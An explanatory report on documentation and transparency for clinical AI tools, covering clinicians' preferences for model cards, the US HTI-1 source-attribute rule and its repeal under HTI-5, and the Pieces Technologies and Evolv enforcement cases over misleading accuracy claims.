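### What clinicians want from these documents

Mingels interviewed eight doctors at specialist Dutch hospitals and eight people who develop or introduce medical AI. They saw three documents about the same model: a model card, the TRIPOD-AI checklist for research papers, and a "Model Facts" label, which presents a model somewhat like a medicine.

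Most participants wanted to know which patients the developer had trained the model on, so that they could compare them with the patient they were treating. One doctor gave the hypothetical example of a model that does not apply to pregnant women, which is easy to forget in daily practice. Participants also found AUC hard to use. Some preferred sensitivity and specificity, because an AUC of 0.88 does not show whether a model has the right balance of misses and false alarms for a particular decision. The entry above gives detection rates but does not describe the training patients.

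Many of the AI experts criticised limitation sections as "underused, poorly highlighted, and filled in too vaguely". One explained that developers without much clinical background struggle to judge which limitations are critical. The experts wanted developers and clinicians to write these sections together. Their proposal seems reasonable for chest drains, where it took a radiologist to see why the difference mattered.

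Participants liked the model card least and the first page of the Model Facts label most, though no document satisfied them fully. This ranking is weak evidence about the formats because everyone saw the documents in the same order. The researchers also deliberately varied the layout, using bullet points in one document, continuous text in another and a table in the third, so people may have been reacting to the layout. There were few volunteers, and some came through the researchers' own contacts. They described what information they wanted but didn't make decisions with it, so experiments are needed to test whether it improves decisions.

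The AI experts and doctors disagreed about warnings inside the software. Some AI experts wanted to block predictions for patients outside a model's scope, or at least show a pop-up. Some doctors replied that they could judge for themselves whether the model suited a patient, since a 72-year-old may be healthier than someone in their sixties. Other doctors expected colleagues to tire of pop-ups and stop reading them.

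### Putting the warning in layers

Participants wanted a short summary inside the software they already use, with more detail on demand. Gilbert, Adler and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Could transparent model cards with layered accessible information drive trust and safety* that health AI cards need links to deeper layers of open, detailed information, along with user testing and integration with regulation. They do not report a trial of such a card.

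For the collapsed-lung tool, the top layer could be one line beside the result: "Misses about 45% of collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain." Clicking it would open the full entry, and a link there would lead to the test data and methods. The nurse or doctor would mostly need the first layer, and the hospital's review committee would mostly need the other two.

The developer would still have to decide when to show the warning. If the software can detect drains, as Annalise CXR can, it could show the warning only on all-clears for patients without a drain. Otherwise the warning would have to appear on every all-clear, including those it does not apply to, and doctors would be more likely to ignore it.

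### Trade secrets, liability and length

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret. Aidoc's card withholds the names of its data partners and the exact size of its training sets. But a hospital can learn that a tool misses 45% of untreated collapsed lungs without learning how to build it. Brittney Harrell works at Nabla, a clinical AI company with a card in CHAI's registry. She argues that transparency means giving evidence of a product's strengths and limits, and that this doesn't require giving away intellectual property. She also found that most of the information for the card already existed. Nabla chose to take part and CHAI was promoting its registry, so less willing companies may find disclosure harder.

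Competition is a better reason for reluctance. The first company to publish a weakness may look worse than rivals that never tested for it, and LexisNexis used the study of legal research tools to advertise against Thomson Reuters. Requiring every developer to report on the same list of subgroups would reduce this disadvantage. Publishing a weakness can also be risky when someone could exploit it, as with a security scanner that misses certain weapons. In such cases, the developer could tell its customers in confidence, through the instructions for deployers that Article 13 requires, rather than in the CHAI registry, which is open to everyone.

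Liability gives developers a reason to be vague. An injured patient's lawyer could use a written entry to prove that the company knew about the gap. Leaving the entry out is also risky, because internal test results may come out in a lawsuit anyway, and the company would then have to explain why it did not warn its customers. A clear warning also shifts some of the responsibility to the hospital, which would have to explain why its staff relied on an all-clear despite being told not to. Hospitals may still prefer this to having no information. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* warns that without clear documentation, users may refuse AI tools out of fear of liability.

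A developer that tries to protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness creates the last problem, which is length. Doctors told Mingels that they and their colleagues have little time to read about a model. Layers help only if the developer puts the right gaps in the top one. One way to choose is to estimate the additional cases a gap would cause a hospital to miss:

$$\text{additional misses per year} = \text{affected patients per year} \times \text{difference in detection rate}$$

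If a hospital had ten untreated collapsed lungs a year and doctors caught none of the ones the tool missed, it would miss about $10 \times 0.35 = 3.5$ more of them than if the tool worked as well as it does for patients with a drain. Any missed case could be fatal, so this gap belongs at the top. A gap that affects only degenerative joint disease, which is rarely urgent, could go in the detailed documentation.

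## The US rule on AI documentation in health records

The United States is withdrawing a documentation rule for medical AI that has already taken effect, while the EU has postponed its own rules. Since January 2025, developers of certified health record software have had to give users 31 items of information, called source attributes, about each predictive tool they supply. This requirement ends on December 28, 2026, because the regulator that introduced it concluded there was no evidence that anyone used or benefited from the information.

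That regulator is the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). It runs the programme that certifies health record software. Developers join voluntarily, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors use certified software, according to National Law Review, so a condition of certification affects the software in almost every hospital.

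### What developers had to disclose

The requirement came from the HTI-1 rule, which ONC published in January 2024. According to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the rule defines a predictive tool as technology that supports decisions by learning relationships from training data and producing a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. Examples include sepsis alerts and scores for a patient's risk of returning to hospital soon. ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains that the requirement also covered other companies' tools if the record's developer offered them to customers as part of its certified product.

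The attributes included who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. Users had to be able to read them in plain language, but a developer could put them behind an extra click or a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024).

Several of the rule's attributes gave developers a place to disclose a conceptual blind spot. The first Epic sepsis model, for example, depended partly on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. The table uses invented entries to show how a developer could have disclosed this.

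| Source attribute | Possible entry |
| --- | --- |
| Out-of-scope use | Do not use a low score to rule out sepsis in a patient for whom nobody has ordered tests or antibiotics. |
| Known risks | An antibiotic order raises the score, so a patient whom doctors have overlooked may score low. |
| Training data | The developer dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. |
| External validation | Results from another hospital, with separate figures for scores before the first order. |

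An attribute could also expose a blind spot the developer had missed. The California Department of Justice (2026), in a comment opposing the repeal, describes a tool that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. The tool predicted how much a patient's care would cost and treated this as a measure of need. Black patients tend to have less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients, and the tool gave them lower scores. In effect, the tool could not tell patients who needed little care from patients who received little. HTI-1 required a description of a tool's output, and a hospital committee that read "predicted cost" there could have seen the problem without any test data.

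The rule had gaps. It made developers describe any external validation they had done but did not require them to do any. Like CHAI's model card, it covered only risks the developer knew about, and much of the required detail on training and testing concerned demographic groups. Hospitals can also add tools from other companies themselves. ONC had proposed that the software should indicate when such a tool came without attributes, but dropped the idea, as Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* reports. A hospital could therefore fail to notice that it had no documentation for one of its tools.

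### A forecast of $3 billion for sepsis

ONC had expected large benefits. In its 2024 analysis, it reasoned that hospitals with better information would choose more accurate tools, and it estimated the savings for sepsis and for hospital stays that good outpatient care might have prevented. For sepsis, it estimated that a move to more sensitive models would save up to $3 billion over ten years.

Before any of that money appears, a hospital has to read the attributes, find a more sensitive model, replace the old one and adjust the new one to its own patients. Staff then have to use it to treat patients earlier. Hospitals do this slowly, as the switch to Epic's second sepsis model showed, so a ten-year benefit was unlikely to be visible after one year.

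The forecast also depended on hospitals being able to identify the better model from the documentation. But a reported sensitivity could include alerts raised after doctors had begun treatment, as with Epic's first model, so the tool with the highest figure might be poor at finding patients whose condition nobody had suspected.

### The argument for repeal

The proposal to end the requirement, known as HTI-5, came out on December 29, 2025, when the office was calling itself ASTP/ONC. In ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), the office gave four reasons:

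1. **No sign of use or benefit.** It had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator has accessed, recorded, or modified" a source attribute. It also had none that the requirement had helped patients, for example by leading a hospital to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on local data. Developers had reported that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to engage with the information.
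2. **No sign of the forecast savings.** It had found no research showing that the attributes had improved how hospitals evaluate or use AI, and it understood that the benefits "are not being realized".
3. **Unequal treatment.** The rule applied to developers of certified health records but not to the many other companies that sell similar AI. ASTP/ONC acknowledged that it lacked the authority to cover them all.
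4. **Innovation.** Developers had said that the requirements were burdensome and held back new products.

ASTP/ONC concluded from the first point that it had been wrong in 2024 to assume that health care organisations and professionals would value the information when deciding whether to use a tool.

The office also cited a January 2025 executive order requiring agencies to review actions taken under the previous administration's order on AI. It acknowledged that it had proposed the source attributes more than six months before the earlier order, but wrote that many of its assumptions and aims had matched that order's. The California Department of Justice replied that, under federal case law, an executive order does not by itself justify changing regulations.

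Comments closed in February 2026, and ONC released the final rule on October 26. It cuts 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven, according to Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. For predictive tools, developers no longer have to display the attributes or keep them up to date, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. Developers also no longer face federal certification audits of how they manage risks and watch for drift, a gradual change in a model's performance.

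The EHR Association (2026), which represents health record developers, was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations. Its statement did not mention source attributes.

### What a year without evidence can show

A lack of evidence counts against a claim only if evidence would probably have appeared had the claim been true. Let $p$ be the probability, before anyone looks, that hospital staff use the attributes. Let $q$ be the probability that such use would produce public evidence within a year. If nobody finds any, and there could be none without use, the probability of use becomes

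$$P(\text{used} \mid \text{no evidence}) = \frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)}$$

When $p = 0.5$, finding nothing lowers the probability to 9% if use would almost certainly have come to light ($q = 0.9$), but only to 47% if it would rarely have come to light ($q = 0.1$).

For source attributes, $q$ was probably low. An administrator who opens a screen in a hospital's record system may leave a log entry, but nobody outside the hospital and its vendor can see it. Research is also slow. The Michigan evaluation of Epic's first sepsis model appeared three years after the model's release. A study of how hospitals used the attributes in 2025 was unlikely to be published by that December.

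The developers were in the best position to count uses of source attributes, and ASTP/ONC knew they could. Elsewhere in the same proposal, it used their reports to show that clinicians relied on another feature, which compares a patient's records from different sources. Epic's customers had used that feature to reconcile 66 million medications, 7 million allergies and 40 million health problems. ASTP/ONC gave no such count for source attributes. The developers' reports it cited covered 2024, before the attributes became available, and full-year reports for 2025 could not have existed when the proposal came out.

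ASTP/ONC cited an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association, written less than four months after users first got access to the documentation. The association's members bear the cost of the requirement and had asked for its removal. They may still be right about busy clinicians, since the doctors Mingels interviewed made the same point. But these developers reported on "clinical users", while ASTP/ONC's conclusion covered whole organisations, including the administrators who choose the tools.

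The office could have surveyed hospitals, since it already publishes national survey results on how they evaluate predictive AI. It could also have commissioned a repeat of the 2021 audit of Epic's model briefs to see whether the documents had improved. The proposal's section on predictive tools cites no such survey or audit. The final rule also makes later measurement harder. According to the investment newsletter *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), developers no longer have to file annual plans for testing their products in real use, and they now report results mainly for data exchange.

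The size of the forecast makes the question of evidence more important. HHS expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $108.1 million a year. The sepsis forecast of up to $3 billion over ten years averages $300 million a year, so the two would be equal if the true benefit were

$$\frac{108.1}{300} \approx 36\%$$

of the forecast. This is only a rough comparison, because $3 billion was the top of the range and the two estimates treat future money differently. On the other hand, source attributes account for only part of the $108.1 million, so a smaller benefit might have been enough to justify them. To support the repeal on cost grounds, ASTP/ONC therefore needed to show that the benefit was close to zero. It showed only that nobody had reported one yet.

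None of this proves that the attributes worked. Supporters of the rule had until February 2026 to submit examples of hospitals rejecting or restricting a tool because of what they read in the attributes, but California's comment contains none.

### Who reads the documentation

Most commenters on the proposal, including professional bodies in medical informatics and radiology, opposed removing the attributes, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the final rule. Some commenters argued that the regulator had looked for the wrong readers. They said a doctor on a night shift has little use for a description of training data, but the committees that oversee AI, purchasing and patient safety need it before the tool goes live.

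The certification criterion fits this view. It requires the software to let "a limited set of identified users" choose which tools to activate (ONC, *Decision support interventions*, 2025). A nurse who gets a sepsis alert did not choose the tool and usually cannot switch it off.

If committees are the main readers, counting how often people open the attributes is a poor measure of their value. In a hypothetical hospital with 3,000 clinicians and an AI committee of ten, if every committee member reads the entry for a new sepsis alert and no clinician does, only 0.3% of staff have opened it. The committee may still have set the alert's threshold, restricted it to certain wards or refused to buy it, and those decisions affect every patient.

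A weakness of this argument is that a committee could get the same information by asking the vendor, without a federal rule or a screen inside the record. In that case, the rule's main benefit was that hospitals did not have to ask and vendors could not refuse. How much this mattered depends on how vendors respond when hospitals ask.

The California Department of Justice has some evidence on this from an inquiry into racial bias in hospital algorithms that it began in August 2022. Many hospitals told the department that they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased. Hospitals generally knew little about how vendors had built their models, and they reported that vendors often treated important information as proprietary. Some had removed race from their data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias. The department's comment does not say how many hospitals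 answered, and the inquiry began well before the attributes became available. The findings are evidence that hospitals lacked the information, but they do not show whether hospitals used it once they had it.

California's evidence of demand is weaker. It cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. The respondents were members of CHAI, which promotes transparency, and they included technology companies. California also writes that the coalition deployed its model cards in 36 health systems, but in its announcement the coalition counted health systems and AI companies together.

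### The answer from opponents, and what ONC accepted

California argues more persuasively that a badly designed document should be redesigned rather than removed. If clinicians found 31 attributes too many, the regulator could have required a short warning for them and a longer file for committees. Dutch doctors and AI specialists asked for much the same arrangement. ASTP/ONC did not discuss a shorter version in its proposal. It proposed removing the attributes for everyone on the grounds that clinicians did not read them.

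On unequal treatment, California argued that ONC should not lower its standard to match companies it cannot regulate, because certification influences what the whole industry offers. The developers have a fair complaint, though. If an Epic tool and a start-up's tool predicted the same condition, only Epic had to publish its tool's known risks, and a careless buyer could conclude that the start-up's tool had none. Removing the rule ends the unequal treatment but leaves buyers with less information about Epic's tool and no more about the start-up's.

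California argued that the proposal considered only developers when it addressed innovation, and that AI may spread faster when people trust it. Neither side offered data on how the attributes had affected the number or quality of new products.

ONC did accept a similar argument about a different part of HTI-5. It had proposed removing all 13 privacy and security criteria, but kept them after most commenters objected. According to Gayed, health care providers feared that they would have to check whether a product had the necessary protections themselves, and that developers would drop some protections to save money. Small and rural providers were the most worried, because they have the least power to negotiate such features into a contract.

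These hospitals have the same difficulty with AI documentation. If a vendor declines to provide subgroup results, a large health system can threaten to buy elsewhere, but a rural hospital with one practical choice of record system cannot. Gayed sees a difference in principle between security and AI documentation, because buyers cannot easily verify security themselves, whereas a vendor's explanation of its own AI is a design choice that the market can handle. This distinction is unconvincing for blind spots, because a hospital cannot tell from a sepsis alert that the alert depends on antibiotic orders, just as it cannot see a security flaw from the login screen.

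ONC said it treated them differently because it had seen no benefit to justify the cost and because the rule affected a fairly small group of developers. The second reason partly weakens the first, because a rule that affects few developers should also cost less in total.

### What other federal rules still cover

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC acknowledged that transparency was valuable but considered algorithm safety a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Many predictive tools built into health records fall outside the FDA's device review, so the nondiscrimination rule is the main federal safeguard left for them.

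That rule, under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision support tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs. California points out that this becomes harder when developers no longer have a federal duty to disclose a tool's inputs.

The nondiscrimination rule would help little with most of the blind spots discussed so far, even if hospitals complied perfectly, because patients with unsuspected sepsis and patients without a chest drain are not protected groups.

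Hospitals had been asking for more federal help. In June 2026, four months before the final rule, HHS leaders reported on responses to a public request for information about AI. *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the health sector wanted support with governance and with evaluating AI tools.

### How many hospitals test their own tools

A 2023 national survey gives some idea of how well hospitals can manage without the attributes. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analyses the survey, in which 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 79% used models from the developer of their health record, the kind of tool that HTI-1 later covered. Only 61% had tested their models' accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested for bias.

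About four in ten hospitals that used predictive models relied on someone else's claims about the models' accuracy. Hospitals that tested the models themselves were more likely to have high operating margins, belong to a larger health system or build their own models. The rest needed the vendor's documentation more and are probably the least able to negotiate for it.

The federal data brief for 2024 is more encouraging. It found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in their health records, up from 66% a year earlier. About four in five of those hospitals evaluated the AI for accuracy, and about three in four evaluated it for bias. Some of the apparent improvement may come from how the question was asked, since Nong and colleagues counted only tests on a hospital's own data.

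Both surveys rely on hospitals' own reports, and neither shows how good the tests were. They also cover years before developers had to provide the attributes, so they cannot show whether the rule had an effect, though they could serve as a baseline for measuring it.

Local tests cannot fully replace documentation, which can help explain a poor test result. Documentation can also keep a hospital from buying an unsuitable tool, whereas most local tests happen after the hospital has signed the contract or at least connected the software.

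### What a hospital now has to ask for

From December 28, a hospital that wants this information will have to get it from the vendor by agreement. Nonalgorithmic recommends making the 31 attributes a condition of purchase and requiring them again with every model update. For each federal duty that is ending, the table gives a contract term that could replace it.

| Duty under HTI-1 | Contract term |
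| --- | --- |
| Give users the source attributes | The vendor provides all 31 before the hospital signs, including for tools from other companies that it resells. |
| Keep them up to date | The vendor announces each model update in advance and supplies new attributes and test results with it. |
| Manage the tool's risks | The vendor tells the hospital within a fixed time about any group of patients for whom it finds that the tool does worse. |
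| Monitor performance over time | The contract names who tests the tool, how often, and what result allows the hospital to switch it off without penalty. |

A hospital that only copies the old list will also copy its gaps. Four further questions would make a blind spot easier to find:

- Which inputs record something that a clinician has already done, such as ordering a test or starting a drug?
- How did the developer decide which patients had the condition, and when it began?
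- Which kinds of case did the tool miss most often in testing, and how many of each were there?
- Who looked through the missed cases, and did that person have clinical training?

The answers are useful even when they are incomplete. A vendor that has never reviewed the cases its model missed should be able to say so, and the hospital would then know it has to review them itself.

The vendor may refuse, particularly if the predictive tool comes with the record system it sells the hospital. Hospitals with existing contracts may have to wait until renewal. Small hospitals could join a purchasing group or ask for the terms that a larger customer has already obtained. Vendors can still publish the attributes voluntarily. They have already built the screens, so leaving them in place would take little work. Keeping the contents correct through each update would take more, and an attribute that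 describes last year's model could mislead a committee that trusts it.

Monitoring will also depend on the hospital's own records. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to track the alerts that staff override and the outputs they reverse, and gives an example from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the total to 84%. Clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. The AI may have passed every doubtful request to a person, so these were not necessarily errors. But somebody with access to the requests that only clinicians approved could look for what they had in common, much as Oakden-Rayner did with missed collapsed lungs.

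Before December 28, while developers still have to provide the attributes, hospitals can also save them for every predictive tool they use, along with each model's version number. The saved copy will go out of date with the next update, but the hospital can compare the new version against it and, if the vendor stops publishing the attributes, use it as a list of specific items to ask about.

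## Two enforcement cases: Pieces Technologies and Evolv

When the federal documentation rule ends, US hospitals will depend more on what vendors choose to tell them. Consumer protection law will still forbid vendors from misleading their customers. In 2024, the attorney general of Texas used it against Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital records. That year, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, also used it against Evolv Technologies, which sells weapon scanners to schools. Both companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no court has decided whether the allegations were true.

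### How Pieces counted severe errors

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, uses generative AI to draft summaries of patients' conditions and treatment for doctors and nurses. In August 2023, it announced that its software had written more than a million summaries, with a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1% (Pieces Technologies, 2023). It later advertised a rate of less than 1 per 100,000, a hundred times lower.

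The two rates are easy to confuse because the 2023 announcement also gives its rate as "<.001", and the later rate is .001%. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the software had written 5.4 million summaries by the time of the settlement. At the first rate, that many summaries could contain up to 5,400 severe errors, compared with up to 54 at the second. Pieces may have improved its software in between, or changed how it counted errors.

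The count depended on a severity scale that Pieces had developed itself. In Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company explains that no industry-wide scale existed for AI summaries of hospital stays. The advertised rate is the product of two numbers:

$$\text{severe error rate} = \text{share of summaries with an error} \times \text{share of those errors classed as severe}$$

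Suppose one summary in 100 contains an error. If the vendor classes one error in 1,000 as severe, it can advertise a severe error rate of 1 per 100,000. If a hospital's doctors would class one error in ten as severe, the rate for the same summaries is 1 per 1,000. A buyer needed the vendor's definition of "severe" to understand the claim, just as buyers of legal research tools needed the definition of "hallucination-free."

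Pieces also credited its low rate partly to human supervision, so the figure may describe the software together with the people who checked it. The company compared its rate with studies in which up to 10% of medical records contained serious factual errors, but the comparison means little unless Pieces and the studies defined a serious error the same way.

A hospital could not have learned what kind of mistake to look for even from an accurate error rate. Neither the state nor the company named a distinction that the software failed to make.

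### What Pieces agreed to tell hospitals

At least four major Texas hospitals were giving Pieces their patients' data in real time. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced that the error rates Pieces advertised were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about its products' accuracy and safety. *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* (Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, 2024) and *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (Rangel, 2024) describe the case in some detail, but neither includes an error rate that the state measured itself.

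The state relied on its Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Hogan Lovells' *Texas AG uses consumer protection law to enforce against B2B clinical health* points out that it applied this consumer law to a product that only hospitals buy. The law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024), but Pieces paid none. It signed an "assurance of voluntary compliance", under which it must not make unsubstantiated claims about accuracy. As Singer and colleagues set out the terms, it must also give customers documentation that covers:

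- the intended purpose of the product, and any training needed to use it properly
- "known or reasonably knowable" risks and limitations, such as injury from inaccurate outputs
- known or reasonably knowable misuses that make errors or harm more likely
- whatever else users reasonably need to understand an output and "monitor for patterns of inaccuracy"

These terms cover conceptual blind spots fairly well. A developer that knew its software often dropped the word "no" would have to tell hospitals. "Reasonably knowable" also makes it harder for a developer to escape the duty by not testing. But the duty binds only one company for five years, and Pieces notes that the state can end it after one year.

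The rule on numbers is weaker because it applies only to metrics that Pieces uses in its marketing (quoted in Troutman Pepper, 2024). If Pieces stops advertising error rates, it no longer has to explain them. For any metric it does advertise, Pieces must explain what the metric means and how it was calculated, or have an outside auditor substantiate it.

Pieces disputes the state's account. It told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also objected that the agreement concerned only how it reported that rate, did not mention safety, and included no evidence of a risk to the public. Its denial has some merit, because the state's announcement was firmer than the settlement, which alleges only that the claims "may have violated" the law. But a misleading rate is also a safety problem if it leads hospital staff to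 believe that severe errors almost never happen and so to check summaries less carefully.

### Scanners that missed knives and flagged laptops

Evolv's main product, Express, is a pair of sensors that people walk between. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, describes how Express uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of concealed objects. Software then has to classify each object as a weapon or not. Evolv marketed Express as a way to screen students without making them empty their pockets or bags. At the time of the complaint, the scanners were in more than 800 schools in 40 states.

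The FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed its Express scanner would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. According to the complaint, the scanners had missed weapons in several schools while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles. Gizmodo's *Feds Say Evolv Is Over-Hyping AI Tech in Gun Detectors* gives an example in which Express missed an off-duty police officer's gun but raised an alarm for a student's lunchbox. In a passage quoted by EFF, a digital rights group, the FTC called the difference between Express and a metal detector "solely a marketing distinction", because Express detects only metal and can react to metal objects that aren't weapons.

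The most serious incident happened in October 2022 at a high school in Utica, New York, whose district had spent $3.7 million on the scanners, according to *Schools Turn to AI to Detect Weapons* (Blad, 2023). A student carried a seven-inch knife past the scanners and stabbed a classmate. The victim, Ehni Ler Htoo, later sued Evolv for misrepresenting its technology, Louisville Public Media (2023) reported.

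After the stabbing, officials raised the scanners' sensitivity, and the false alarm rate doubled to 50%. In a school of 1,000 students, unnecessary stops would rise from about 250 each morning to about 500. If one student has a knife and the scanner detects it, the guards must find it among some 500 other alarms. The district cancelled its contract.

The false alarms suggest that the problem was more than a badly set threshold. A setting that stops half of all harmless students is little better than searching everyone, so Express was probably poor at telling some knives from everyday metal objects. Confirming this would require knowing the share of knives it caught at each setting, which the FTC's announcement does not include, though Ferguson writes that the higher settings could detect weapons more reliably.

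Alarm rates can be much lower elsewhere. EFF reports that a 2024 trial on the New York City subway produced 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans (4%), and that officers recovered 12 knives and no guns. If the scanners flagged all 12 knives, about 9% of alarms were correct. Passengers may carry fewer large metal objects than students with school laptops, so a low rate on the subway might not predict a low rate in a school. Neither percentage measures how many knives the scanners missed.

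In 2023, Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting to catch more knives. It told customers that the setting would still miss some knives and cause more false alarms, and that they might need more staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts so that staff could divert harmless items by hand. The advice was useful, but following it made Express more like the cheaper metal detectors it was supposed to improve on.

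### What the 2022 test had found

Testers had found the problem with knives seven months before the stabbing. In March 2022, the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security published a report on Express, giving it an overall score of 2.84 out of 3. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* says Evolv had paid the centre but presented the report as validation by a "trusted, fully independent third party".

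The detailed findings were much less favourable. Express missed large knives 42% of the time and detected certain pistols only 92% of the time, according to Truth in Advertising, a consumer group. IPVM, which covers security equipment, puts the detection rate for all knives at 53%. The testers recommended "full-transparency to potential customers". The FTC alleged that Evolv instead worked with the centre to remove negative information from the report, and did not disclose that it had helped design the test.

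If that is true, Evolv knew about the gap well before the stabbing. Pieces must have known how it classified errors, but the accounts of the settlement do not show that it knew its advertised rate was wrong.

The BBC reported the knife results in 2022, but several districts bought the scanners anyway. Columbus, Ohio, signed a $3 million contract two months before an April 2023 stabbing at one of its high schools, according to NBC Chicago. Schools in Louisville agreed in 2023 to spend $11.7 million over two years, when the FTC investigation was already public. Government Technology reports that Baltimore's schools signed a $5.46 million deal during the investigation.

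These districts may have considered the evidence and still chosen the scanner, because they cared mainly about guns or preferred a scanner that finds about half of knives to no scanner. A Utah district said in KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* that fewer students brought weapons after it installed Express. The scanner may have deterred them, but a district that counts only the weapons it finds would also see a drop if students learned how to get weapons past the scanner. The district pays $280,000 for a four-year lease, or $70,000 a year, and $250,000 a year for security staff, so staff account for nearly four-fifths of the cost.

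### A right to cancel for 65 school customers

A federal court approved the settlement in December 2024. Under the order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv may make ten kinds of claim only if they are not misleading and it has reliable evidence for them. These include claims about detection accuracy, false alarm rates and test results. EFF described this as a complete ban on such claims, which would prevent Evolv from telling schools how many knives its scanners miss. The actual order allows Evolv to disclose this but does not require it to.

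Some schools also got 60 days to cancel their contracts. They had to have signed between April 2022 and June 2023, and the order excluded those that had:

- run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying
- bought 15 or more scanners
- bought and installed more scanners over 45 days after first using them at a school

The FTC dictated the wording of the notice to these schools and barred Evolv from adding any other message. The notice says that, according to the FTC, "some of our marketing claims about Evolv Express were misleading", but it does not mention knives, false alarms or sensitivity settings. A principal who wanted to know what the scanner missed had to follow a link to the FTC's website.

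Evolv (2025) announced that five of the 65 eligible customers cancelled and four others bought more scanners. The company presented this as evidence of satisfaction, but schools that did nothing kept their contracts automatically, and the notice did not include the information they would need to judge the scanner. All five that cancelled asked to keep using their scanners until the end of the school year, which suggests that replacing a scanner at short notice is hard even for a dissatisfied customer.

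No school got money back, because the FTC had sued under a section of the FTC Act that, after a 2021 Supreme Court decision, allows orders about future conduct but not refunds. Ferguson thought even the right to cancel was at "the very edge" of the agency's authority, but he supported it because it only stopped Evolv from enforcing contracts it had allegedly won by deception. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, agreed that the claims were deceptive but argued that the FTC could not add a cancellation right to contracts that had none. If courts took that view, a school misled about a scanner in a later case could get less help from the FTC than Evolv's customers did.

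Evolv disagreed with the allegations. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024), Evolv's interim chief executive argued that the case was about "past marketing language" and that the FTC had not challenged the technology's fundamental effectiveness. The FTC did not order Evolv to change or withdraw its Express scanner, but the complaint alleged that the scanner had failed to detect weapons, so the dispute was not only about wording.

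| | Pieces | Evolv |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who raised the problem | State investigators | Testers in 2022, then a school after a stabbing |
| Advertised figures | Must explain or have audited | Must have reliable evidence |
| Known limitations | Must disclose to customers | No general duty to disclose |
| Penalty | None | None |
| Duration | Five years, or less if the state agrees | Ban on misleading claims is permanent |

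### What a trial on site could have shown

Evolv said it had always encouraged customers to test its scanners independently. But in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on Evolv Technology*, a group of outside testers recalls that when they asked about the scanners in 2021, Evolv would not let them run tests, and they could not buy a scanner elsewhere.

The FTC probably excluded schools with a 30-day pilot because they had already seen how the scanner performed. That is reasonable for false alarms, which staff notice right away, but a missed knife goes unnoticed unless somebody uses it. For example, the data NBC Chicago obtained from schools in Rockford included five knives found and repeated alarms for laptops, but could not include knives that nobody found.

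To measure misses, a school has to send known weapons through. Suppose a security officer carries a large knife through ten times, in different places on the body and in different bags. If Express misses such knives 42% of the time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one miss is

$$1 - 0.58^{10} \approx 99.6\%$$

In less than an hour, a school could therefore have disproved the claim that Express detects all weapons. Comparing settings or kinds of knife would take many more attempts, but not a large budget.

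A hospital could not have checked Pieces' claim in this way, because the advertised error rate was so low. If staff review $n$ summaries and find no severe errors, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about $3/n$. To confirm a rate below 1 per 100,000, they would have to review about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors.

Hospital trials are far smaller. In one described by Stanford University (2026), 11 doctors on a 24-bed unit received AI-drafted discharge summaries every morning for ten weeks. That is at most $24 \times 70 = 1{,}680$ summaries. Even if none had contained a severe error, the true rate could still have been about 1 in 560. That estimate is optimistic, because many of the summaries would have described the same patients on different days.

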